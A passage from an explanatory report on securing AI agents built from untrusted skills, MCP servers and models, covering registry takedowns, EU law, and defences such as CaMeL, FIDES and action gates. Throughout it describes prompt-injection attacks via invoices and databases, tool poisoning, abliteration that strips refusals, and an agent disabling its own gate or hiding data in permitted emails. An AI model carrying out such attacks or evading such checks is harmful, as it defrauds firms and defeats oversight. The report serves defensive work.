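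Finding the copies can be the longest step. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign in which the original account had already disappeared. On 26 November, the security firm AIR Security still found the malware in 487 public repositories, 413 of them forks, which are copies made with GitHub's copying function. Another 20 belonged to a genuine developer, and because the attacker had altered them using a stolen token, they needed cleaning rather than deletion. One of the malicious skills was still on Skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

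### How long removal takes

Harmful releases of well-known packages tend to disappear much faster than harmful skills:

| Component | Registry | Time the harmful release was available |
|---|---|---|
| axios, a popular JavaScript package | npm | 3 hours |
| durabletask, an official Microsoft package | PyPI, the main registry for Python code | Hours |
| postmark-mcp | npm | About 8 days |
| Paperclip skills | Skills.sh and GitHub | 22 days |

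An expert quoted by ReversingLabs gave the axios figure. As the SANS Internet Storm Center points out, the May 2026 durabletask case also shows that a release from a genuine publisher account isn't always genuine.

With the Paperclip skills, the delay was in noticing the attack. Zenity Labs spotted it late on 1 August, and the platforms removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing about it. The same attacker had put two packages on PyPI in July. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, probably because more people watch new releases there. Yet downloads of both were recorded until 26 July, so finding a malicious package may not immediately stop people from getting it.

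ClawHub has sometimes been slow to act even after a warning, as with the skill that JFrog reported in March. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that at least eight of the skills they had confirmed as malicious were still public when their report appeared.

Removing a component quickly may also achieve little if its publisher can return. ClawHub removed the fake ClawHub tool on 3 February 2026, but a renamed copy was online the same day and soon had nearly 100 installations, according to Snyk. Registries should therefore record how often removed files and publishers return, as well as how quickly they are removed. Blocking known file hashes would catch exact copies, but not a skill whose publisher had changed a few words.

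### When people disagree about removal

Removing a password stealer is uncontroversial, but deciding whether to remove a model without safeguards is harder. Language models usually refuse some harmful requests. Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses. Disabling that part, a technique called abliteration, makes the model far more likely to answer such requests.

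Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. The dispute is about what counts as "designed". In October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 labelled as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same publisher still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another publisher's version, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", also remained online. When asked, Hugging Face didn't explain why it had treated the models differently.

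Supporters of tighter rules point to what these models can do. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 exploited known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test with its safeguards removed, complied with every harmful request. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but argues that offering the modified model to everyone is different.

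Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, replies that an altered model simply answers questions and need not serve a harmful purpose. Security testers, for example, may need a model that will write an attack on their own systems. Arditi says he feels torn.

Enforcement that depends on a model's name is hard to defend because it punishes publishers who describe their work openly and leaves similar models online under vaguer names. A registry could instead consider whether the publisher trained the model for attacks, how well it performs them and who can download it. It should apply the same test to every version and explain each decision.

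npm's rules for "dual-use" packages, which have legitimate functions that resemble malware, offer a useful example. Publishers must declare such a package and include a file explaining its intended use. They can't drop the declaration in later versions, and making it doesn't guarantee approval. A similar rule for models would give honest security researchers a way to publish, though it wouldn't settle which capabilities are too dangerous to share.

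### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) applies to companies that store content for users in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 16 requires these hosts to let anyone report illegal content and to decide on reports promptly and objectively. Article 17 generally requires a host that removes a component to tell the publisher why, even if the component broke only the host's own rules. Platforms above a certain size must also give people at least six months to challenge decisions.

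The Act doesn't require hosts to check every upload. But a host that learns of illegal content and fails to act quickly can lose its protection from liability. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't in itself make the model illegal content, so many of those cases will depend on Hugging Face's own policy. Article 14 requires hosts to enforce such policies diligently, objectively and proportionately. The Act has no general exemption for open-source work, but it covers only services normally provided for payment, so it may not apply to some volunteer registries.

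The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers software and devices supplied commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their product that attackers are exploiting. They have 24 hours to send a first warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification, and 14 days after a fix becomes available to send a final report. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, including those that could introduce malicious code into users' systems. A firm that sold an assistant containing a component like postmark-mcp would therefore probably have to report it and warn its customers.

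Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to choose outside components carefully, including free ones, and supply security updates. Where appropriate, these updates must install automatically by default, and users must be able to postpone them or opt out. A seller that pins its components will still be responsible for fixing them.

People who share free and open-source software outside a commercial activity don't have these duties. Organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines under the Act. Under the Act's preamble, hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially. The Act defines software as computer code, a definition that fits an MCP server better than a skill that contains only plain language.

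The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a necessary security update. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for defects the software introduces.

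The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. The invoice firm therefore couldn't use it to recover a payment sent to the wrong account, and someone whose emails postmark-mcp had copied couldn't use it to claim for the breach of privacy. Both would have to rely on other law, such as contract, fraud or data protection law.

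## Building a safe system from untrusted components

A firm that builds a product from other people's components may be held responsible for the harm they cause, so it has to decide how much damage any one component should be able to do. Checking components beforehand makes it less likely that a bad one gets in, but the design of the system determines what a bad one can do if it does get in.

### How small risks add up

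Suppose each component has a 0.5% chance of being malicious, the rate used earlier for ClawHub. A system with 20 independent components then has a 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup> ≈ 9.5% chance of containing at least one malicious component. With five components, the chance is about 2.5%.

If a builder installs only skills that ClawHub's language-model scanner has passed, the risk per skill falls to about 1 in 415, but the risk for a system of 20 skills is still 4.7%. To get the system's risk below 1%, the risk per skill would have to be about 1 in 2,000.

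Real components are not independent, because one attacker often publishes many of them. If twenty skills come from one publisher, their safety depends largely on whether that publisher is honest. The chance that at least one fails is therefore lower than the calculation suggests, but a dishonest publisher may cause several to fail together. Removing components that the system hardly uses lowers the risk without this drawback and with little loss to the system.

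### Components that are harmless alone

A combination of components can be dangerous even if each one is honest. At the invoice firm, the mailbox server has to read private mail, and the assistant has to process supplier invoices, which contain text from outside. If the assistant can also send messages, an attacker can write an invoice with instructions to forward the mailbox to a stranger, and the assistant may follow them. A reviewer who examined the three abilities separately would see no problem with any of them.

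One component can also change how an agent uses another. In a demonstration by Invariant Labs, a malicious tool for adding numbers made an agent redirect email it sent through a trustworthy server. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since 20 components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, replaced these tests with labels. A language model labelled each skill's risky outputs and sensitive inputs, and nine rules specified which output is dangerous with which input. Four of the rules cover most of what a builder needs to look for:

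| One component supplies | Another component | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked outside text | Runs commands | The attacker's command runs |
| Unchecked outside text | Fills in the details of a sensitive action | A payment goes to the wrong account |
| Passwords or private data | Sends data over the network | Theft |
| Misleading claims | Saves them in memory or settings | False information affects later tasks |

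Of ClawHub's 2,500 most-downloaded skills, 499 (20%) matched at least one rule. Guo and colleagues drew a network of these skills with 75,373 connections and concluded that the risks are systemic. But a connection only means that two skills have the same kind of risk, and nobody tested whether an attack could pass from one to the other. If 255 skills had the same label, they would produce 32,385 connections, roughly the number reported for data theft. The rule matches make the 499 skills candidates for review, and the size of the network adds little to that evidence.

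There is better evidence that harmless tools can become harmful in combination. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks using chains of individually harmless tools had success rates above 90%. Erik Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that a person could also use two models that each seemed safe when tested alone to complete harmful tasks. A strong model that refused harmful requests solved the difficult parts, which looked innocent, and a weaker but more compliant model did the rest. A registry that tested the models separately could have approved both.

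### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta proposed a simple rule for such combinations. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The invoice assistant has all three, so under this rule it may prepare payments, but a person must approve them.

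The rule is easy to apply and prevents the most obvious kind of data theft. But an agent with only two of the properties can still cause serious harm. For example, an agent that reads web pages and can publish under the firm's name could be tricked into posting something false, even without access to private data.

Splitting a task between two sessions can also defeat the purpose of the rule. If one session reads the invoices and passes its notes to another that makes payments, the notes can carry hostile text from an invoice into the second session. The rule applies to each agent as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish an invoice that affects the amount of a payment from one that affects who receives it. A builder can use the rule to decide which systems need a closer look, then control access and the flow of data in those systems.

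### Listing components and limiting their access

The builder first needs a list of the components and what each one can reach. Publishers' declarations are a poor source for this list. They are rare, and Pandey and colleagues found that 59% of the 770 skills that declared any tools understated what they could do. A declaration also lists only the tools the agent may use without asking for permission.

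The ability to run commands deserves particular attention because a skill that has it can usually also read files and use the network. Half of the skills in the study showed signs of being able to run commands, and 13% showed signs of access to passwords or keys.

For the invoice assistant, the list might look like this:

| Component | What it needs | What the builder should withhold |
|---|---|---|
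| Mailbox server | Read access to the invoice folder | Other folders, sending and deleting |
| Downloaded model | The text of each invoice | Network access and passwords |
| Hosted planning model | The bookkeeper's request and tool descriptions | The text of the invoices, where possible |
| Accounting server | Reading orders and drafting payments | Releasing payments |
| Skill's script | Two totals to compare | Files, network access and passwords |

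Each component should then get its own credentials with only the permissions in the middle column. If all of them share the office account's password, a thief needs to compromise only the weakest. Separate credentials also let the firm cancel one component's access without stopping the others, and use the log to tell which component did what.

The builder can enforce the same limits on the computer itself by isolating each local program in a container, a restricted environment that can access only selected files and network addresses. Isolation matters because approvals persist in many agents. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which a skill, once approved, could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval. The researchers used it to run ransomware.

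Builders can't assume that the agent's own program provides this isolation. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full permissions in Claude Code, unless the user turns on the isolation it now offers.

Network limits would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which sent its blind copies through the email service it was supposed to use. Preventing that requires a rule about who can receive email, enforced outside the server. With a remote server, the builder can only limit what the server receives.

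### Keeping outside text away from decisions

An isolated agent can still follow instructions in a hostile email and misuse its remaining permissions. Information-flow control addresses this by recording where each piece of data came from and restricting what that data may influence. These restrictions don't depend on recognising hostile text, so an attacker can't get around them by rewording an instruction.

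As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. One plans but never sees outside text, and the other reads outside text but has no tools. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for two things: a summary of the day's mail for the manager, and a payment for an invoice from Harlow Paper. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox and pay a different account. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

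1. The planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches the mail, has it summarised, sends the summary to the manager, extracts the invoice details and drafts the payment.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program without a language model, runs these steps. It stores the mail in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The reading model writes the summary and extracts the invoice details. The hidden instruction may corrupt these results, but it cannot add a step to the program, so nothing forwards the mailbox.
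4. The interpreter attaches a record to each result, showing which sources it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against the firm's rules. The summary can go to the manager, who may read the mail. The payment fails the check if the account number came from an email.

The last step protects the payment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a similar example of an email that changes a recipient's address, which the interpreter blocks because of where the address came from. The builder can let legitimate payments through by having the program take Harlow Paper's account number from the firm's supplier records and only the amount from the invoice. A person would then need to confirm the number for any supplier that is new or has changed banks.

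Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a more flexible design from Microsoft called FIDES. CaMeL's planner has to foresee every branch of the task before any mail arrives, whereas the planner in FIDES works step by step and can react to what it finds. Every piece of data carries two labels, one for whether the firm trusts it and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any of the sources was untrusted, and its permitted readers are only those who may read all the sources:

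readers(*x* and *y* combined) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If only the bookkeeper and the manager may read an email, and only the bookkeeper and the supplier may read an order, then only the bookkeeper may read a text based on both.

With FIDES, the same request would go like this:

1. The planner fetches the mail. Because the mail is untrusted, FIDES hides it in variables and shows the planner only their names.
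2. The planner asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise the hidden mail. The summary goes into another variable with the same labels.
3. The planner sends that variable to the manager. The rules allow this because the decision to send it did not depend on untrusted text, even though its contents did.
4. The planner asks the separate model whether there is an invoice from Harlow Paper and permits only the answers yes and no. Such an answer has no room for an instruction, so the firm's rules can let the planner read it.
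5. The planner drafts the payment with the amount still hidden in a variable. If it opened the invoice itself, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and FIDES would block the payment.

A hostile email can still make the summary wrong or empty in both designs. The labels guarantee only that the manager receives the summary from the right person through the right channel.

A small firm can get part of this protection without either system. Its invoice-reading model can run without tools and return only the amount, as a number, and a supplier chosen from a list of known suppliers. Free text from the invoice then never reaches the model that plans the payment.

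### What the protection costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace. It plants hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The overall percentages below are weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, and all success rates come from runs without attacks.

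| Agent | Successful attacks | All tasks completed | Banking tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 82% | 98.8% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 41% | 37.5% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% | 65.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 52% | 52.5% |

The zeros exclude a few cases that the benchmark counted as attacks but the researchers, on review, did not. The table shows that the label checks provide the guarantee and that hiding data makes the checks less disruptive. Even so, FIDES completed only about half of the tasks. Many of the failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid.

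CaMeL did even worse on ordinary tasks in a later comparison. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw is a rival design and the test required adapting CaMeL's code, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated.

The extra model calls also cost money. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The FIDES version added 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the whole history again at every step.

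These drawbacks are more acceptable for payments than for research or writing, where mistakes are easy to correct. A builder can apply the strict design only to the part of the system that handles money.

Both designs treat the tools and their descriptions as trusted, which is a particularly important gap in an open marketplace. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes tool poisoning from the attacks it covers. A builder who gets tools from strangers should write the descriptions that the planner sees, or at least review them and pin the version. The builder must also isolate the tools, because the labels don't restrain the tools' own code.

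### Newer designs

Kolluri and colleagues developed Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. Prudentia's planner is given the security rules in advance, so it can avoid steps that would break them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without needing approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that required approval for every consequential action.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found weaknesses in CaMeL's tracking, including one that arises because its interpreter runs inside an ordinary program that retries failed attempts. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language designed to track such dependencies and proved its guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

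In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, turning on CaMeL's rules halved its success rate to 37.5%. The new agent completed roughly twice as many tasks and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures came from the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. The attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request.

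The attack worked because the agent can endorse data, meaning it can deliberately treat untrusted data as trusted. Without that ability, it would have blocked the attack but also failed honest tasks of the same kind. Recording where data came from cannot solve this problem, because genuine and fake requests come from the same place. A firm that processes invoices faces this problem every day, and it does better to check each invoice against an order and a known account number than to trust or refuse them all.

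Systems with several agents have another weakness. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

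The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted and carried out their plans correctly. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated requests from the coordinator as trusted. The notification agent read the planted instruction as part of its task and sent the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each request into a trusted instruction and a set of variables that the receiving planner cannot read. They tested it on 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the two-part requests. Most of the improvement therefore came from protecting the individual agents, at least against the benchmark's attacks, which were not designed to pass from one agent to another.

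The strongest models also lost less usefulness. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Splitting the requests lowered those two models' success rates by less than one further point. These tests used no rules about where data may go, and such rules would probably have lowered the success rates further.

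GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any of this protection, but good models may still need it, because a fixed benchmark cannot rule out that attackers who adapt to a particular model would succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that such attackers have had some success against every leading model tested.

### Checking actions outside the model

Information-flow control requires the builder to label data and often to rebuild the agent. A simpler safeguard is a gate, a program that checks each action before it happens, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. The gate should be ordinary code that the agent cannot alter, because hostile text could manipulate a second language model used as the gate.

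Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, tested such a gate, which their firm, Pheo, sells. They started with 29,257 ClawHub skills that all three scanners and ClawScan had rated clean. Of these, 705 contained instructions for the agent to do something that many operators forbid, most often to download a program from the internet and run it immediately. Taneja and Weber based their judgement of what many operators forbid on two widely used security standards, not on a survey of operators.

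One company published 506 of the 705 skills, all with the same ordinary installation command. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found that the gate had classified 92 correctly, and none of those 92 showed signs of malice. The scanners were right that the skills were not malicious, but a bank may still not want an agent to install unreviewed software. That decision depends on whose computer it is, which a registry's operator cannot know.

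The researchers then had an agent install such skills in isolated containers. The agent attempted a forbidden action in 23 of 53 cases, and the gate stopped all 23. The test was small, using one agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 and one run of at most four turns per skill. The result is consistent with a true success rate for the gate as low as 85%. The researchers also chose skills that documented a forbidden action, so 23 in 53 is not the rate of attempts for ClawHub as a whole.

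A related experiment shows why reading a skill cannot replace monitoring the agent that uses it. Of the 144 commands that the agent ran while following 39 skills, only two appeared word for word in the instructions. About a third were of a kind found in none of the skill's code examples, although these were all general commands rather than commands from a more dangerous category.

None of these skills was designed to deceive the gate. When the researchers rewrote dangerous commands in eight different ways, the gate detected an average of 52% across the methods. It missed every case in which one command downloaded a program and a later one ran it, because it checks each command separately. The gate also runs on the same computer as the agent, which could in principle turn it off. A gate in front of the accounting server, running under a different account, would be harder to evade, and it would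 only have to check payments instead of every possible command.

### How many approvals a person can give

Taneja and Weber's gate interrupted each skill installation with an average of 3.2 approval requests, enough that people might stop reading them. Letting ordinary commands run without approval would have reduced the average to 0.5, leaving only requests for actions that the gate never allows automatically.

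Some systems stop requiring human approval after a number of approved actions without a problem, often ten. If the agent would cause a problem in a share *ε* of cases, the chance of *N* clean results in a row is (1 − *ε*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For *N* = 10, this is 5% when *ε* is 25.9%, so ten clean results cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, an agent that fails a quarter of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence takes 59 clean results. These results also come from a period when a person was supervising the agent and may have rejected its worst proposals.

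Information-flow labels can reduce approval requests by limiting them to actions that break a rule. Kolluri and colleagues tested this with o3-mini. The agent that asked about every consequential action needed about 48 approvals in total across the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19.

Prudentia can also ask a person to approve a source of data instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can read and endorse the email once rather than approve ten actions. This saves time, but a hasty approval then affects all ten actions. Endorsing the source suits a colleague's list of tasks better than a batch of invoices from outside.

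The content of approval requests matters as well as their number. A bookkeeper learns almost nothing from "Allow the accounting tool?" A useful request would show the supplier, the amount, the account number and its source, and highlight any difference from the last payment.

### Harm within the rules and how to undo it

An attacker may be able to do harm using only permitted actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the system is allowed to send email, an attacker can try to hide private data in a plausible message. At the invoice firm, a genuine supplier could inflate its bills slightly, and every payment would still go to an approved account.

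Narrower limits reduce the possible loss. The firm could cap the amount per payment and per day, allow email only to existing contacts, and require a second person to approve any payment above either cap. With a daily cap of $5,000, an attacker who goes unnoticed for three days can take at most $15,000.

Some skills cause harm without taking any action that a gate could examine. The money-radar skill on ClawHub, for example, only steered its users' choice of bank. Taneja and Weber say their gate would miss skills that give an agent far more access to private data than it needs, because no single command looks excessive. Reviewers who read the whole skill are more likely to notice such problems.

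The firm therefore also needs to find out what happened and reverse it. For each action, a log that the agent can't edit should record the request, the tool call, the component's version and the source of the data. Taneja and Weber's system signs each log entry and links it to the previous one. This reveals later changes to the log but doesn't stop an agent from turning off the gate before acting.

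How easily the firm can undo an action depends on how it set the action up. It can restore a deleted file from a backup and cancel a payment that waits until the next morning, but it cannot recall an email that someone has read. A builder can make many actions reversible by having the agent create drafts and delaying their release. Human approval is most useful for the actions that remain irreversible.

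### Wrong answers and shared failures

Permission systems don't catch accidental errors. If the downloaded model misreads a 7 in the amount as a 1, the payment will be permitted and correctly labelled, but the amount will be wrong.

The usual remedy is redundancy. The firm could have two models read each invoice and send it to the bookkeeper if their readings differ. If each model misreads 2% of invoices and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. For a firm with 200 invoices a day, that is an average of one every 12.5 days.

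However, models' mistakes are often related. Suppose half of each model's errors come from a shared weakness, such as difficulty reading handwriting. Both will then be wrong on about 1% of invoices, or two a day, which is 25 times as many as if their errors were independent. If they misread an invoice in the same way, nobody will notice. A third model with the same weakness wouldn't help, because it would agree with the other two.

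The pair with related errors would also look better in everyday use, because its models disagree on about four invoices a day, compared with about eight for two models with unrelated errors. A builder who judged the system by how rarely a disagreement required help would choose the related pair, even though it is worse.

Models derived from the same base model are especially likely to fail together. An adapter or further training usually changes a model only slightly, so most of what the base model learned remains, including its mistakes and gaps. A backdoor in the base may also survive, and hostile text that works on one version is likely to work on another. Components from five different publishers may therefore contain nearly the same model. Builders should check which base each model came from, although publishers don't always say.

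Choosing models from different companies helps, but does not guarantee independence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tested two checkers for a web-browsing agent. GPT-5 examined a screenshot of the page and Claude Haiku 4.5 examined its underlying code. One image-manipulation attack evaded the checks even when the researchers set them to favour security and accepted many false alarms. The checkers also had trouble telling fake cookie notices from real ones. With both checkers running, the system used 6.57 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

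A short program is often a cheaper and more independent check than a second model. It can add up the lines of an invoice and compare the total with the amount due and the original order. It can also verify the check digits that many account numbers contain, and those in an IBAN reveal any single misread digit. A program could check all 200 invoices this way in well under a second, and it would not share a language model's trouble with handwriting.
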